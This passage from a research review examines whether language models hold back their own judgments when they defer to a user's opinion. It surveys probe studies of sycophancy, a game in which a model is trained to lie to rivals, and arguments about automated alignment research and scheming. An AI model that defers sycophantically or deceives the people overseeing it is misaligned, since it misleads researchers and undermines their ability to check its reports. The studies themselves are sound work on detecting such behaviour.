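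The kind of pressure may also limit how widely the results of Baez and colleagues apply. Their users state an opinion first and then object without giving reasons. On factual questions, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that largely different heads were involved when the user objected without offering another answer than when the user proposed one. The second turn doesn't explain this difference, because eight of the ten most important heads were the same as in a single-turn conversation when the user rejected the model's answer and proposed another. The setup of Baez and colleagues falls between these cases, so their results may not apply well to a researcher who simply writes that she favours A.

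### Labelling agreement without an answer key

Researchers need to compare sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement to find what is specific to it. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this for arithmetic and simple facts, where an answer key can be used to tell the two apart. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (a cosine similarity of about 0.99), and the activations distinguished only agreement from disagreement. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07.

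They also removed the directions for sycophantic agreement from the activations. After that, their method could no longer detect sycophantic agreement in any layer, but it could still detect genuine agreement in the later layers. Pandey, and Baez and colleagues, compared agreeing with disagreeing on opinions, so their comparisons would mix sycophantic and genuine agreement.

The separation depends on knowing which answer is correct and on checking that the model knows it too. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept a question only if it passed four tests without a user opinion:

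- The model gave the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best answer.
- The correct answer kept a lead of that size in every paraphrase of the question.
- The entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, was at most 1.5 nats.
- At least 80% of 50 sampled answers were correct.

For approaches A and B, the model's most common neutral answer could replace the correct answer. Agreement with the researcher would count as contrary if it went against that neutral answer. The model could still be updating legitimately, so the third-party control would remain necessary. The thresholds would need adjusting. Entropy over two options can't exceed 0.69 nats, so a limit of 1.5 would exclude nothing, and a lead of 2.7 to 1 is only a 73% preference, which may be too weak to call a view.

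### Detecting deference and recovering the answer

Suppose that a probe could perfectly detect when a model was deferring to the user. If there were only two options and the model deferred to the user by answering A, we could infer that it would have answered B without the user's opinion. But this wouldn't establish that anything inside the model represents B as its own answer during the conversation. Under the redirected-retrieval account, the model could represent the user's preference for A without ever working out that B was better.

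Adding a third answer option would make the difference measurable. Suppose a user favours A on every question, and the model's neutral answer is B on half of them and C on the other half. The probe for deference would give the same reading for both halves. A probe that recovers a withheld answer would have to distinguish the B questions from the C questions while the model endorses A.

Huang and Cai show that internal states can help predict deference. They used earlier checkpoints and related models to predict how far pressure would move a finished model's verdict on each moral account. They first based the prediction on each of these models' answers with and without pressure. Adding that model's internal states reduced the prediction error further, by up to 26% of the error that remained when they used only its answers without pressure. They did not predict which verdict the finished model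 would prefer without pressure.

### Moral dilemmas and political opinions

In *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, the blogger haliseker asked two small reasoning models 52 yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas, then repeated each question with the user stating the opposite of the model's first answer. The Qwen-based model switched its answer in 31.2% of cases and the Llama-based model in 11.9%. The project is self-published and tests two models, but it includes controls that some of the papers lack.

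A probe on the activations seemed to predict whether a model would switch, with an AUROC of 0.788. But predicting from the dilemma alone gave 0.783, because models switch more often on some dilemmas than on others. After haliseker subtracted each dilemma's average activations, a linear probe scored 0.54, close to guessing. A non-linear probe scored 0.672 on dilemmas left out of its training. In a separate comparison, the score rose from 0.571 before the model began to reason to 0.702 at the end of its reasoning.

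Across repeated runs of one dilemma, the activations before reasoning were almost identical whether or not the model later switched. This is expected, because the same prompt produces the same activations and randomness enters only when the model samples its words. A contrary internal answer could still be present in every run, including those where the model keeps its position. Subtracting each dilemma's average is a suitable control for predicting switches, but it would hide such an answer by removing any representation of the original answer that stayed the same across runs.

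The model's written reasoning gives little sign that it was withholding a different view. In 73% of the cases where it switched its answer, the model built a new moral argument for the user's side. For example, it first answered yes because that would save the most lives, then answered no because each person has a right to life. It explicitly deferred to the user in only 15% of switches. The model may have been rationalising, or the user's objection may have led it to weigh the dilemma differently.

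Switches were also concentrated on dilemmas where the model's first answers were already inconsistent. On the dilemmas where it rarely switched, it gave the same first answer 99.5% of the time. The model may have had no stable view to withhold in many of the cases that look most sycophantic.

Attempts to steer the models away from switching mostly failed. Effects that looked large in pilots with fewer than 30 cases disappeared in tests with about 130 cases. On one borderline dilemma, haliseker found that switching became more common after adding the steering vector, its opposite or a random direction. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence unless random directions have less effect.

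*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) measures models' answers to political questions, not their internal states. It separates the effect of a user's political identity from the effect of her opinion on the question. On the study's scale, Llama 3.3 70B moved 4.6 points in response to an identity and 10.3 in response to an opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved 15.8 points in response to an identity but moved away from stated opinions. If a prompt says that the user is a conservative and also states her view on taxes, a probe could be responding to either. An experiment on approaches A and B should likewise vary the researcher's background separately from her opinion.

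### An experiment that could recover a withheld answer

A better experiment would use the tested model's own neutral answer, read the activations before the reply, and look for that answer instead of for agreement. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write several hundred judgment questions with three options each, covering many fields. Shuffle the options so that their order and letters carry no information.
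2. Ask the tested model each question in separate conversations, with several wordings and no opinion from anyone. Keep the questions on which it chooses the same option at least 90% of the time.
3. Train a probe on conversations in which the model decides which option is most promising but then has to name one that the researchers picked at random. The probe learns to predict the neutral answer from the activations just before the reply. If the model were free to name its own choice, the probe could simply learn to read the word it was about to write.
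4. Take questions that were not used for training and add a message in which the user favours an option other than the neutral answer. Prepare matching versions in which she only mentions that option, or in which a colleague favours it. Atwell and colleagues have templates for moral judgments that differ only in whether "I" or a named person holds the belief, although their reason for the belief would have to come out.
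5. Record the activations before the model writes anything, and again at the end of any written reasoning. Then select the conversations in which the model goes on to endorse the user's option.
6. Test whether the probe picks the neutral answer over the third option, which neither the user nor the model had chosen. Guessing would be right half the time.

Suppose the model endorses the user's option in 90 conversations where its neutral answer was different. Guessing would identify the neutral answer in about 45 of them, and in 55 or more only about 2% of the time. Identifying it in 70 would be good evidence that the activations contain information about the neutral answer while the model is deferring.

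The probe could still get that score by learning what kinds of approach the model usually prefers and recognising them in the question. Researchers should compare the probe with a text classifier given the whole prompt, and with a probe trained to predict the same answers from another model's activations. If either does as well, the result doesn't show that the tested model had worked out its own answer.

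If the probe does better than both, the researchers could steer the model along the direction the probe found, with random directions as a control. In the running example, strengthening the state for B should make the model more likely to recommend B and to give B a larger share of a grant. The researchers would also need questions on which the model's neutral answer differs from the answer it attributes to specialists, to check which of the two the state represents.

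If the probe fails to recover the neutral answer when the model defers to the user, the result would be harder to interpret than a success. The user's opinion may have replaced the neutral answer, or the probe may not work outside the artificial conversations used to train it. Researchers could test the probe on new questions with no user opinion, and on the versions where the user only mentions an option. If it works in both cases but fails when the model defers, the opinion is more likely to have replaced the neutral answer.

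The main practical difficulty is finding enough cases where a model switches to the user's opinion even though its neutral answers are stable. Such cases will be rare if other models behave like the two that haliseker tested, so researchers would need either a very large set of questions or a model that defers more often.

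## Whether probes for truth and moral judgment can recover a model's view

The experiment proposed above requires a new probe, trained on hundreds of judgment questions. It would be simpler to apply an existing truth probe to the sentence "A is more promising than B". If the model endorsed A to the researcher while the probe scored this sentence as false, that would be some evidence that the model still represented B as better. But the probe would have to work on judgments as well as facts, and keep working when the model defers to a user.

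### How far truth probes transfer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well truth probes transfer between kinds of statement in Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions (a triangle has three sides), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds (Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethical judgments. They put each statement in the model's reply, averaged the residual stream over the reply, and trained a linear probe on each kind. Every probe also worked well on the other four kinds. For example, the probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

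The transfer to ethics is encouraging, but the ethical items were easy. They came from ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, and describe behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong, such as telling a jury the correct information. The model's own judgment on such items usually matches most people's, so the probe could be detecting either. Ying and colleagues did not test moral questions on which informed people disagree.

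The probes did much worse on sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions from MMLU when nobody had given an opinion. They then added a user who claimed a PhD and relevant experience and named an answer. In the sycophantic examples, the user named a different answer and the model switched to it. Each had a control with the same biography and question, in which the user named the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not tell them apart by detecting agreement.

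Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on this test, close to guessing. But a probe trained on sycophancy examples scored above 0.95 on new ones, and a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best single probe. So Llama's activations do differ between sycophantic answers and the controls, but probes trained only on ordinary true and false statements don't pick up the difference.

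Ying and colleagues call the sycophantic answers lies, which assumes that the model still represents its original answer as true. If the user's opinion instead changes which answer the model retrieves, as in the redirected-retrieval account, the model is not lying and a truth probe should not flag the answer. This is more plausible when users claim expertise, because their expertise is evidence that they are right.

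The jointly trained probe's success does not show that it can recover the model's view. The probe may only detect answers the model would not normally give, and Ying and colleagues did not test whether it could identify the option the model had abandoned.

Post-training (the stages after pretraining) seems to widen the gap between how models represent truth and sycophancy. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitions, facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophantic answers in base and chat models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. The chat score is higher than 0.55 probably because the training data and probe settings were different. In two Qwen models, the gap widened only when they penalised large probe weights more strongly, so the result depends partly on how the probe was trained.

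A direction that works on every dataset may also have little to do with how the model chooses its answers. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along such a direction, the model's preference for correct answers on factual questions fell slightly, whereas steering along most directions that worked on only one dataset raised it slightly.

### Similar probes can look unrelated

Ying and colleagues also found cosine similarities near zero for most pairs of truth directions, including pairs where a probe trained on one dataset worked almost perfectly on the other. This suggests that the low cosine similarity between Pandey's opinion and factual directions is weaker evidence than he thought that they carry different information.

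This can happen because ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension equally, although activations barely vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction:

similarity(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √[(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁)(*w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)]

Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first entry of the activations has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of only 0.01, the similarity weighted by these variances is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83. The two probes would classify most examples the same way.

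Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. The low similarity Pandey found is therefore weak evidence that models represent opinions and facts differently. Baez and colleagues have better evidence about Llama because they also tested each probe on the other subject.

### Recovering someone else's opinion

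Since judgment questions have no answer key, a method that finds a model's view without labels would be especially useful. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was an early attempt at this for factual questions. It takes a yes-or-no question, adds each answer in turn, and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one. It also penalises probabilities near 50%, so that the probe has to choose. For each question, the training minimises

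[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]².

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method's developers argued that few things in a model other than its knowledge would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose half the questions end in "banana". A probe could output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" on those questions, and the reverse on all the others. Its loss would be zero, although it had learned nothing about the answers. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, so they also ran experiments.

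In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, processed film reviews, each followed by a randomly chosen statement that Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately, but not whether the review was positive. The activations still contained information about the review, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

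These models are old, and in one trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. But the problem applies directly to approaches A and B, where the researcher takes Alice's place. If we trained such a probe on conversations where users state their preferences, it might recover those preferences. A reading of A would then look as if the model had changed its view, when the probe had only found the opinion in the prompt.

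### When the training labels cannot tell two things apart

Labels don't solve this problem if two properties always coincide in the training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) showed this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer that the game requires, because the two are always the same in those conversations.

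Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game until it gave false answers in every test conversation with a rival. He trained a probe to predict the true bit from final-layer activations in ally conversations. When he tested it on rival conversations, its AUROC was 0.006, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the probe's AUROC for the required answer was 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them.

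A probe for judgments would have the same problem if researchers trained it only on neutral conversations, where the approach the model prefers is also the one it is about to name. This is why the proposed experiment makes the model name a random option during the probe's training.

An ambiguous probe can still be right. In two other models, which gave rivals the same bit whatever the truth was, probes trained on ally conversations tracked the true bit fairly well (0.815 and 0.969). Mixed training succeeded, but it used about twice as many examples. The bit was also written in the prompt, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the text.

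In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 at later layers, which is better evidence that the probe read something the model had computed. However, no model in this version both answered allies correctly and deceived rivals reliably.

Jayabahu also applied a probe from the original game to the harder version without retraining it, and its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. A new probe trained on the harder version scored 1.000 at some layers. The probe in the proposed experiment could fail the same way when the model defers to a user.

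### Endorsing a claim without representing it as true

A model may agree with a user much as it plays a character, by writing claims that it does not represent as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied role-playing with ten historical figures and five general characters from past eras. They compared false statements that a character would have believed with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have believed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Because both kinds of statement are false, a difference in how the model represents them can't come from a difference in truth.

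One study used truth probes with a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the scores of statements the character would have believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended such claims 14% of the time. It spoke convincingly as the character but was not very committed to the character's false beliefs.

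More intensive training had larger effects. Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of a character's voice and worldview, raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model broadly misaligned. In that model, the truth scores of false statements that denied or defended historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Two models can therefore endorse false claims at similar rates even though their internal truth scores differ considerably.

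They found another direction, which separated statements the character would believe from those it would reject. Its cosine similarity with the truth direction was −0.003, which they take as evidence that endorsement and truth are distinct in the model. They are probably right, but Ying's results show that a similarity near zero doesn't rule out a shared signal. Testing each probe on the other's task would be better.

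The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds. After the light character training, statements that the character would have believed scored 0.43, but the training had raised their score by only 0.05, so most of it must have come from something else. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track plausibility or coherence. This would be a serious confound on judgment questions, where both approaches might sound plausible and the one described more persuasively might score higher.

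In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play experiments, truth probes still classified a character's beliefs as largely false, but in Ying and colleagues' study they could not detect sycophantic answers. These results seem to conflict, but the instructions may explain the difference, since a professor's answer to a physics question is evidence about physics, while a prompt to play Darwin is no evidence that the aether exists. Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the statements in the user's message, whereas Ying and colleagues measured the model's own replies. It is unclear which setup is closer to the case of a researcher who favours approach A.

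### Moral topics and moral verdicts

Many probes trained directly on moral content detect only the topic. For example, a probe can detect that "stealing medicine for a dying child" raises a moral question without revealing the model's stance on whether the theft is justified.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each probe separated neutral sentences from sentences about one of the six concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment. The concerns are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

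The six directions were distinct but partly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent how moral concerns are related, although the similarity could reflect emotional intensity.

He then trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would prolong the patient's agony by hours. Each dilemma's direction overlapped 2.7 times as much with the directions for its own two concerns as with those for mismatched concerns. He concludes that the model represents the moral tension, "not a pre-resolved judgment".

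The experiment doesn't support the second part of that conclusion. The probes learned to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, and the labels didn't indicate which side of a dilemma was right. The probes therefore identify what a dilemma is about, not the model's stance on it. If a model internally represented the nurse as justified, nothing in the training would have led the probes to detect that.

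Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, came closer to measuring a stance. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words. Some pairs concerned morality, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others concerned prudence, manners, taste or the use of evidence, such as verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it. They gave each phrase, followed by either "is morally" or just "is", to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They treated the probabilities the models assigned to next words such as "acceptable" and "wrong" as the verdict.

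Liga and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time from the better phrase into the worse one to see which heads changed the verdict. In every model, the ten heads they had identified as moral accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on other pairs. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in ETHICS by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

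These heads therefore help produce many kinds of verdicts, and might also contribute when a model compares research approaches. But Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the better phrase, and no user expressed an opinion. Like Ying's ethical items, the pairs show how a model produces a verdict that nearly everyone shares.

They also examined features from sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few learned patterns. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, features that had seemed to detect moral content turned out to follow the word "morally". Their average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Changing the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally" raised the average to 0.096, and changing the last word of the moral prompts to "typically" lowered it to 0.007. A probe for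 promising approaches could similarly be detecting the word "promising".

The models did represent which standard applied to a phrase. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", each model agreed with the annotators 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models, removing the direction for the moral category weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%. The topic therefore has some influence on the verdict, but we can't tell how a model answers a question just from the fact that it recognises the question as moral.

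### Political topics and political opinions

In work on political opinions, it is also unclear whose stance a probe detects. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that political perspectives correspond to roughly linear directions in a model's activations. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to find such directions. Researchers run a model on pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements and look for differences in the activations. They can then use the directions they find to classify opinions or steer the model.

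Both statements in a pair can concern the same issue, so this contrast captures more than a topic. But the labels describe the statements, not how the model would answer a neutral question. A probe trained this way on statements for and against approach A might respond to the researcher's opinion as soon as she wrote it. To show that such a direction represents the model's own view, researchers would need issues on which that view differs from the one expressed in the text.

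Other political probes detect only that a topic is sensitive, whatever position the model takes on it. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on nine models to separate questions about subjects that China censors, such as Tiananmen Square, from matched questions on other subjects. The probes were perfectly accurate on their training examples, whether the model answered factually, deflected or repeated propaganda.

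The political direction still affected the answers. When Frank removed it from the activations of four models, censorship disappeared. Three of the models then mostly gave accurate answers, while the fourth often described the wrong historical events. A direction can therefore strongly affect what a model says without representing a stance. In a steering experiment, a model might withdraw its praise for A only because the direction makes it more willing to criticise any user's idea.

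### Controls for a probe of judgments

Frank's training accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because he used 48 questions and each activation vector had thousands of entries. With so many more entries than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels. Similarly, a straight line can separate any one of three points in a plane from the other two, as long as the three are not on one line.

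Probes trained to distinguish food from technology also classified their training examples perfectly, and so did probes trained on shuffled political labels. On examples left out of training, probes trained on shuffled labels were about 50% accurate, while those trained on the real labels were 73% to 100% accurate. When Frank trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, accuracy at the best layers of eight models averaged 94% to 100%. He chose those layers after seeing the results, and some test sets had only two questions. Even so, the models clearly represented something that the censored subjects had in common.

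A judgment probe needs the same tests. Researchers should train it on questions from some fields and test it on others, then repeat both steps with shuffled labels. If a question appears in several wordings, they should all have the same shuffled label and all be in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe could do well on the test by recognising reworded training questions.

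The model's neutral answer supplies the label, so each question must be asked in several wordings. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that changing only the contested terms in a political question switched which side open-weight models supported in 16.9% of matched comparisons. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that wording, language and answer format all affect a model's measured political position. The proposed experiment therefore excludes questions with unstable neutral answers.

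Rewording also helps to test the probe. Its reading should reverse when A and B change places, and stay the same when other words replace "promising". Liga's result with "morally" suggests that a probe responding to the word "promising" might pass the first test but fail the second.

The proposed comparison with a text classifier also matters. Schouten and colleagues note that an earlier truth probe's readings correlated with sentence length and word frequency, and a model's preferences may follow equally simple cues. If a model prefers the approach with the longer description on 80% of questions, a classifier that counts words would predict its neutral answer 80% of the time, so a probe that was right 82% of the time would add very little. Making the descriptions equally long would remove this cue, but a classifier based on the whole prompt could reveal others.

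Researchers can adapt Farquhar's experiment with Alice to test whose opinion the probe detects. They could add a sentence in which someone with no relevant knowledge favours A or B at random, keep only the cases where the model's answer stays the same, and check whether the probe's reading changes. If it does, the probe is probably detecting opinions in the prompt.

A probe's accuracy can also depend on whether it is trained once or retrained for each type of conversation. Jayabahu tried both methods on the same Llama model, with 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. The retrained probes' AUROC for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 across the versions, while the AUROC of the probe trained once ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had been perfect on conversations with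 allies.

If researchers trained one probe on neutral conversations and another on conversations in which the user favours A, a difference between their readings could come from the probes rather than from the model. Using the same probe for both avoids this problem, but a probe can fail when the format changes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their truth probe on plain text and tested it in the chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe did no better than guessing at layers 24 to 30, but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. Before looking for a withheld judgment, researchers should check that the probe still recovers the model's known answers from neutral conversations in the same chat format and at the same layer.

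## When an AI endorses a researcher's preferred alignment approach

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to check that they do. Suppose the researcher in the running example wants to train AI systems on tasks that people can't reliably check. Approach A is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges the argument. Approach B is to train a system on easier tasks that people can check and rely on its skills carrying over to harder ones. She tells a model that she favours A and asks which approach her team should pursue. If the model endorses A only because she favours it, the team may spend a year on A, wrongly believing that it has an independent second opinion.

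### Alignment tasks with a measurable outcome

For some alignment tasks, the team wouldn't need the model's opinion. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate program. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

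closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each of three to five benchmarks. Fractions of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore give a mean of 0.4 rather than 0.5, and a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero overall.

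Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced researchers. The agents had an advantage because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs after seeing a result.

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that started from a researcher's preferred idea. In 30 runs, the agent had to implement one person's proposal faithfully before it could improve or abandon it. These runs reached about the same scores as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. An agent would have gained nothing by praising a poor proposal, because the benchmarks determined whether the proposal worked.

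No comparable score exists for choosing between A and B. Either approach would matter most for systems more capable than today's, and developers can't safely deploy such a system just to see whether it misbehaves. They have to judge how well results from weaker models will apply to more capable ones, and informed people disagree about that.

The difference is one of degree, since someone also had to judge which benchmarks to use. The sycophancy benchmarks in the study measure whether a model abandons the truth to agree with a user's stated belief. A method could score well on them and still produce a model that defers to the researcher about A and B. Benchmarks and audits can also miss serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe.

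### The argument about automated alignment research

Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are concerned with that kind of research. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and discuss a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. They assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they don't covertly pursue a hidden goal, and argue that the plan could still fail:

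1. The plan has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing it involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is deciding what an honesty test in the laboratory implies about behaviour after deployment. Others are combining pieces of evidence that may share the same error, and choosing which research directions to pursue.
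3. Agents that learn these tasks from human feedback will make systematic errors that people don't notice.
4. Such errors are likely to be harder to find than those in human research. Training selects for work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistake, share errors because they share weights and training data, produce more work than people can check, and use arguments that people can't follow.
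5. Later events can't be relied on to correct the errors, because a mistaken assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system first.
6. Agents must therefore perform these tasks reliably the first time. Human approval is not enough to train them, and the two main alternatives, generalisation from easier tasks and methods such as debate, both have unsolved problems.

The fourth premise seems the least certain. Human researchers also write to convince reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors in AI-generated research are still relatively easy to catch. The fifth premise is more convincing for a final safety assessment than for a choice between approaches. If A is a poor choice, the team might learn this from a year of disappointing results, although it would have lost that year.

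Deference to researchers would worsen several of the problems the argument describes, though the argument doesn't depend on it. If reviewers who favour an alignment approach tend to approve reports that favour it, training on their approval will teach agents to agree with them. This would happen on the tasks where reviewers are worst at recognising mistakes. It would also weaken a check on research directions, because agents would tell the people who set the direction that they had chosen well.

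Deference also makes evidence look more independent than it is. Suppose ten agents each report that approach A is more promising. If they reached their conclusions independently and each report doubled the odds on A, the ten reports together would raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. If all ten are repeating the researcher's opinion, their reports provide no evidence beyond that opinion.

### Agreement with researchers' opinions

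Perez and colleagues built an early test of such deference in 2022, using statements from a survey of language-processing researchers. The prompt described a user with a view on a statement and asked the model whether it agreed with the statement. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* gives an example in which Maya, an AI ethicist, strongly believes that it is unethical to build systems that predict people's psychological characteristics. The model then has to agree or disagree with almost the same claim.

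The 2023 study reran this test on Google's PaLM models, together with similar tests on philosophy and politics. Larger models repeated the user's opinion more often. Training the smallest model to follow instructions raised its rate of doing so by 26.0% on average across the three tests. As a control, the researchers removed the user's biography, and the models then matched that user's opinion about as often as random guessing would. A model with a firm view on every statement would also match half the time if the users took each side equally often, so this result doesn't show that the models had no views of their own.

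Maya is also a specialist, and she gives reasons, including privacy and discrimination, so a model that moves towards her view may be updating legitimately. In the 2023 study's preliminary checks, commercial assistants such as ChatGPT showed no significant sycophancy, but in Yang's more recent opinion test, finished open models agreed in over 90% of cases. The tests used different formats, so these results don't establish a trend.

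Some items in the original survey are closer to the choice between A and B. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked 327 active researchers whether most of the recent work in certain areas, including the interpretation of opaque models, was "on the wrong track". Respondents split almost evenly on other questions, such as whether language models could understand language.

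Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement. Respondents greatly overestimated the field's confidence in benchmarks and in scaling up existing methods. A model trained on what researchers write may have learned the same mistaken view of the field's opinions. Comparing an internal state with both the survey results and the model's prediction of what specialists think would help show whose view it represents.

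### How the researcher phrases her preference

A newer study suggests that the result could depend heavily on the researcher's wording. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. He asked about both options in each decision so that a model's own preference between them would cancel out.

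When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", models agreed 24 percentage points more often on average than when the user simply asked whether Luna was the better choice. The increase appeared in 105 of the 106 models. But asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 48 points more often when the user stated a choice first and 28 points less often when the user asked the "right?" question.

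Agreeing with the plain statement may be reasonable, because an owner's preference largely settles which name is better for her cat. But the tag question reveals the same preference, so reasonably taking that preference into account can't explain why the tag question had the opposite effect in many models. Parikh concludes that these models respond to the form of the request, and doesn't treat their resistance to the tag question as evidence of independent judgment. A researcher's preference for debate is also much weaker evidence that debate will work than an owner's preference for a name is that the name is better for her cat.

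The same models can also look more or less sycophantic depending on how the neutral question is worded. When a user was choosing a cat's name, models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. The rate fell to 31% when the prompt listed both names the user was considering, and rose to 71% for "Should I go with Luna?" Measured against these three baselines, the tag "right?" changed agreement by −7.1, −1.4 and −17.0 points, respectively. Parikh recommends comparing versions of the same sentence instead.

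### AI judgments of research proposals

Whether a model withholds its neutral judgments of research would matter little if those judgments were worthless. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with human reviewers on 70 one-page proposals by student teams, covering 20 research questions. The prompts contained no user opinion, so the study is about the quality of the models' judgments, not deference.

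GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the human average than a typical reviewer's were, with an average error of 0.48 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.57. It was less good at ranking proposals on the same question, which is closer to choosing between A and B:

| Judge | Agreed with the panel on the better of two proposals | Picked the panel's top proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 83.1% | 70% |
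| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.3% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 59.8% | 30% |

The human figures are probably somewhat inflated, because each reviewer's own ranking seems to count towards the panel average. Most of the models did worst relative to people on novelty and feasibility, which are central to whether an approach is promising.

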